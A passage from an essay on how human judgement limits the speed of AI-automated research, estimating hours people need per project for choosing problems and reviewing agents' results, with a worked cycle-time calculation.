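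Four hours may be plenty for the choice. The researchers in TASTE spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, so reading ten proposals to pick one would take less than two hours. But the researchers hardly agreed with each other in those quick judgements. People also have to write the measure of success, read the results and catch mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

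Narrow tools would probably need more of this attention than general ones, because a general model can sometimes report that the goal looks wrong. A company with narrow tools may therefore need closer to 40 hours per project, and one with good general assistants closer to four.

People can be the bottleneck even when there are enough of them, because their decisions take time. Suppose a team takes two days to choose its next problem and agents take 28 days to work on it. If the agents' part shrinks to two days, the cycle falls from 30 days to four, making it 7.5 times as fast. Choosing the problem then takes half the cycle, so, as Gwern Branwen pointed out, faster agents can at most double the pace again. The team could choose the next problem while the current project is running, but then it would choose without seeing the result.

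People who only choose problems may also get worse at it. If Oliver Sourbut is right that taste goes out of date without fresh experience, they will need to examine experiments closely, not just read summaries that agents write. That would add to the hours each project needs.
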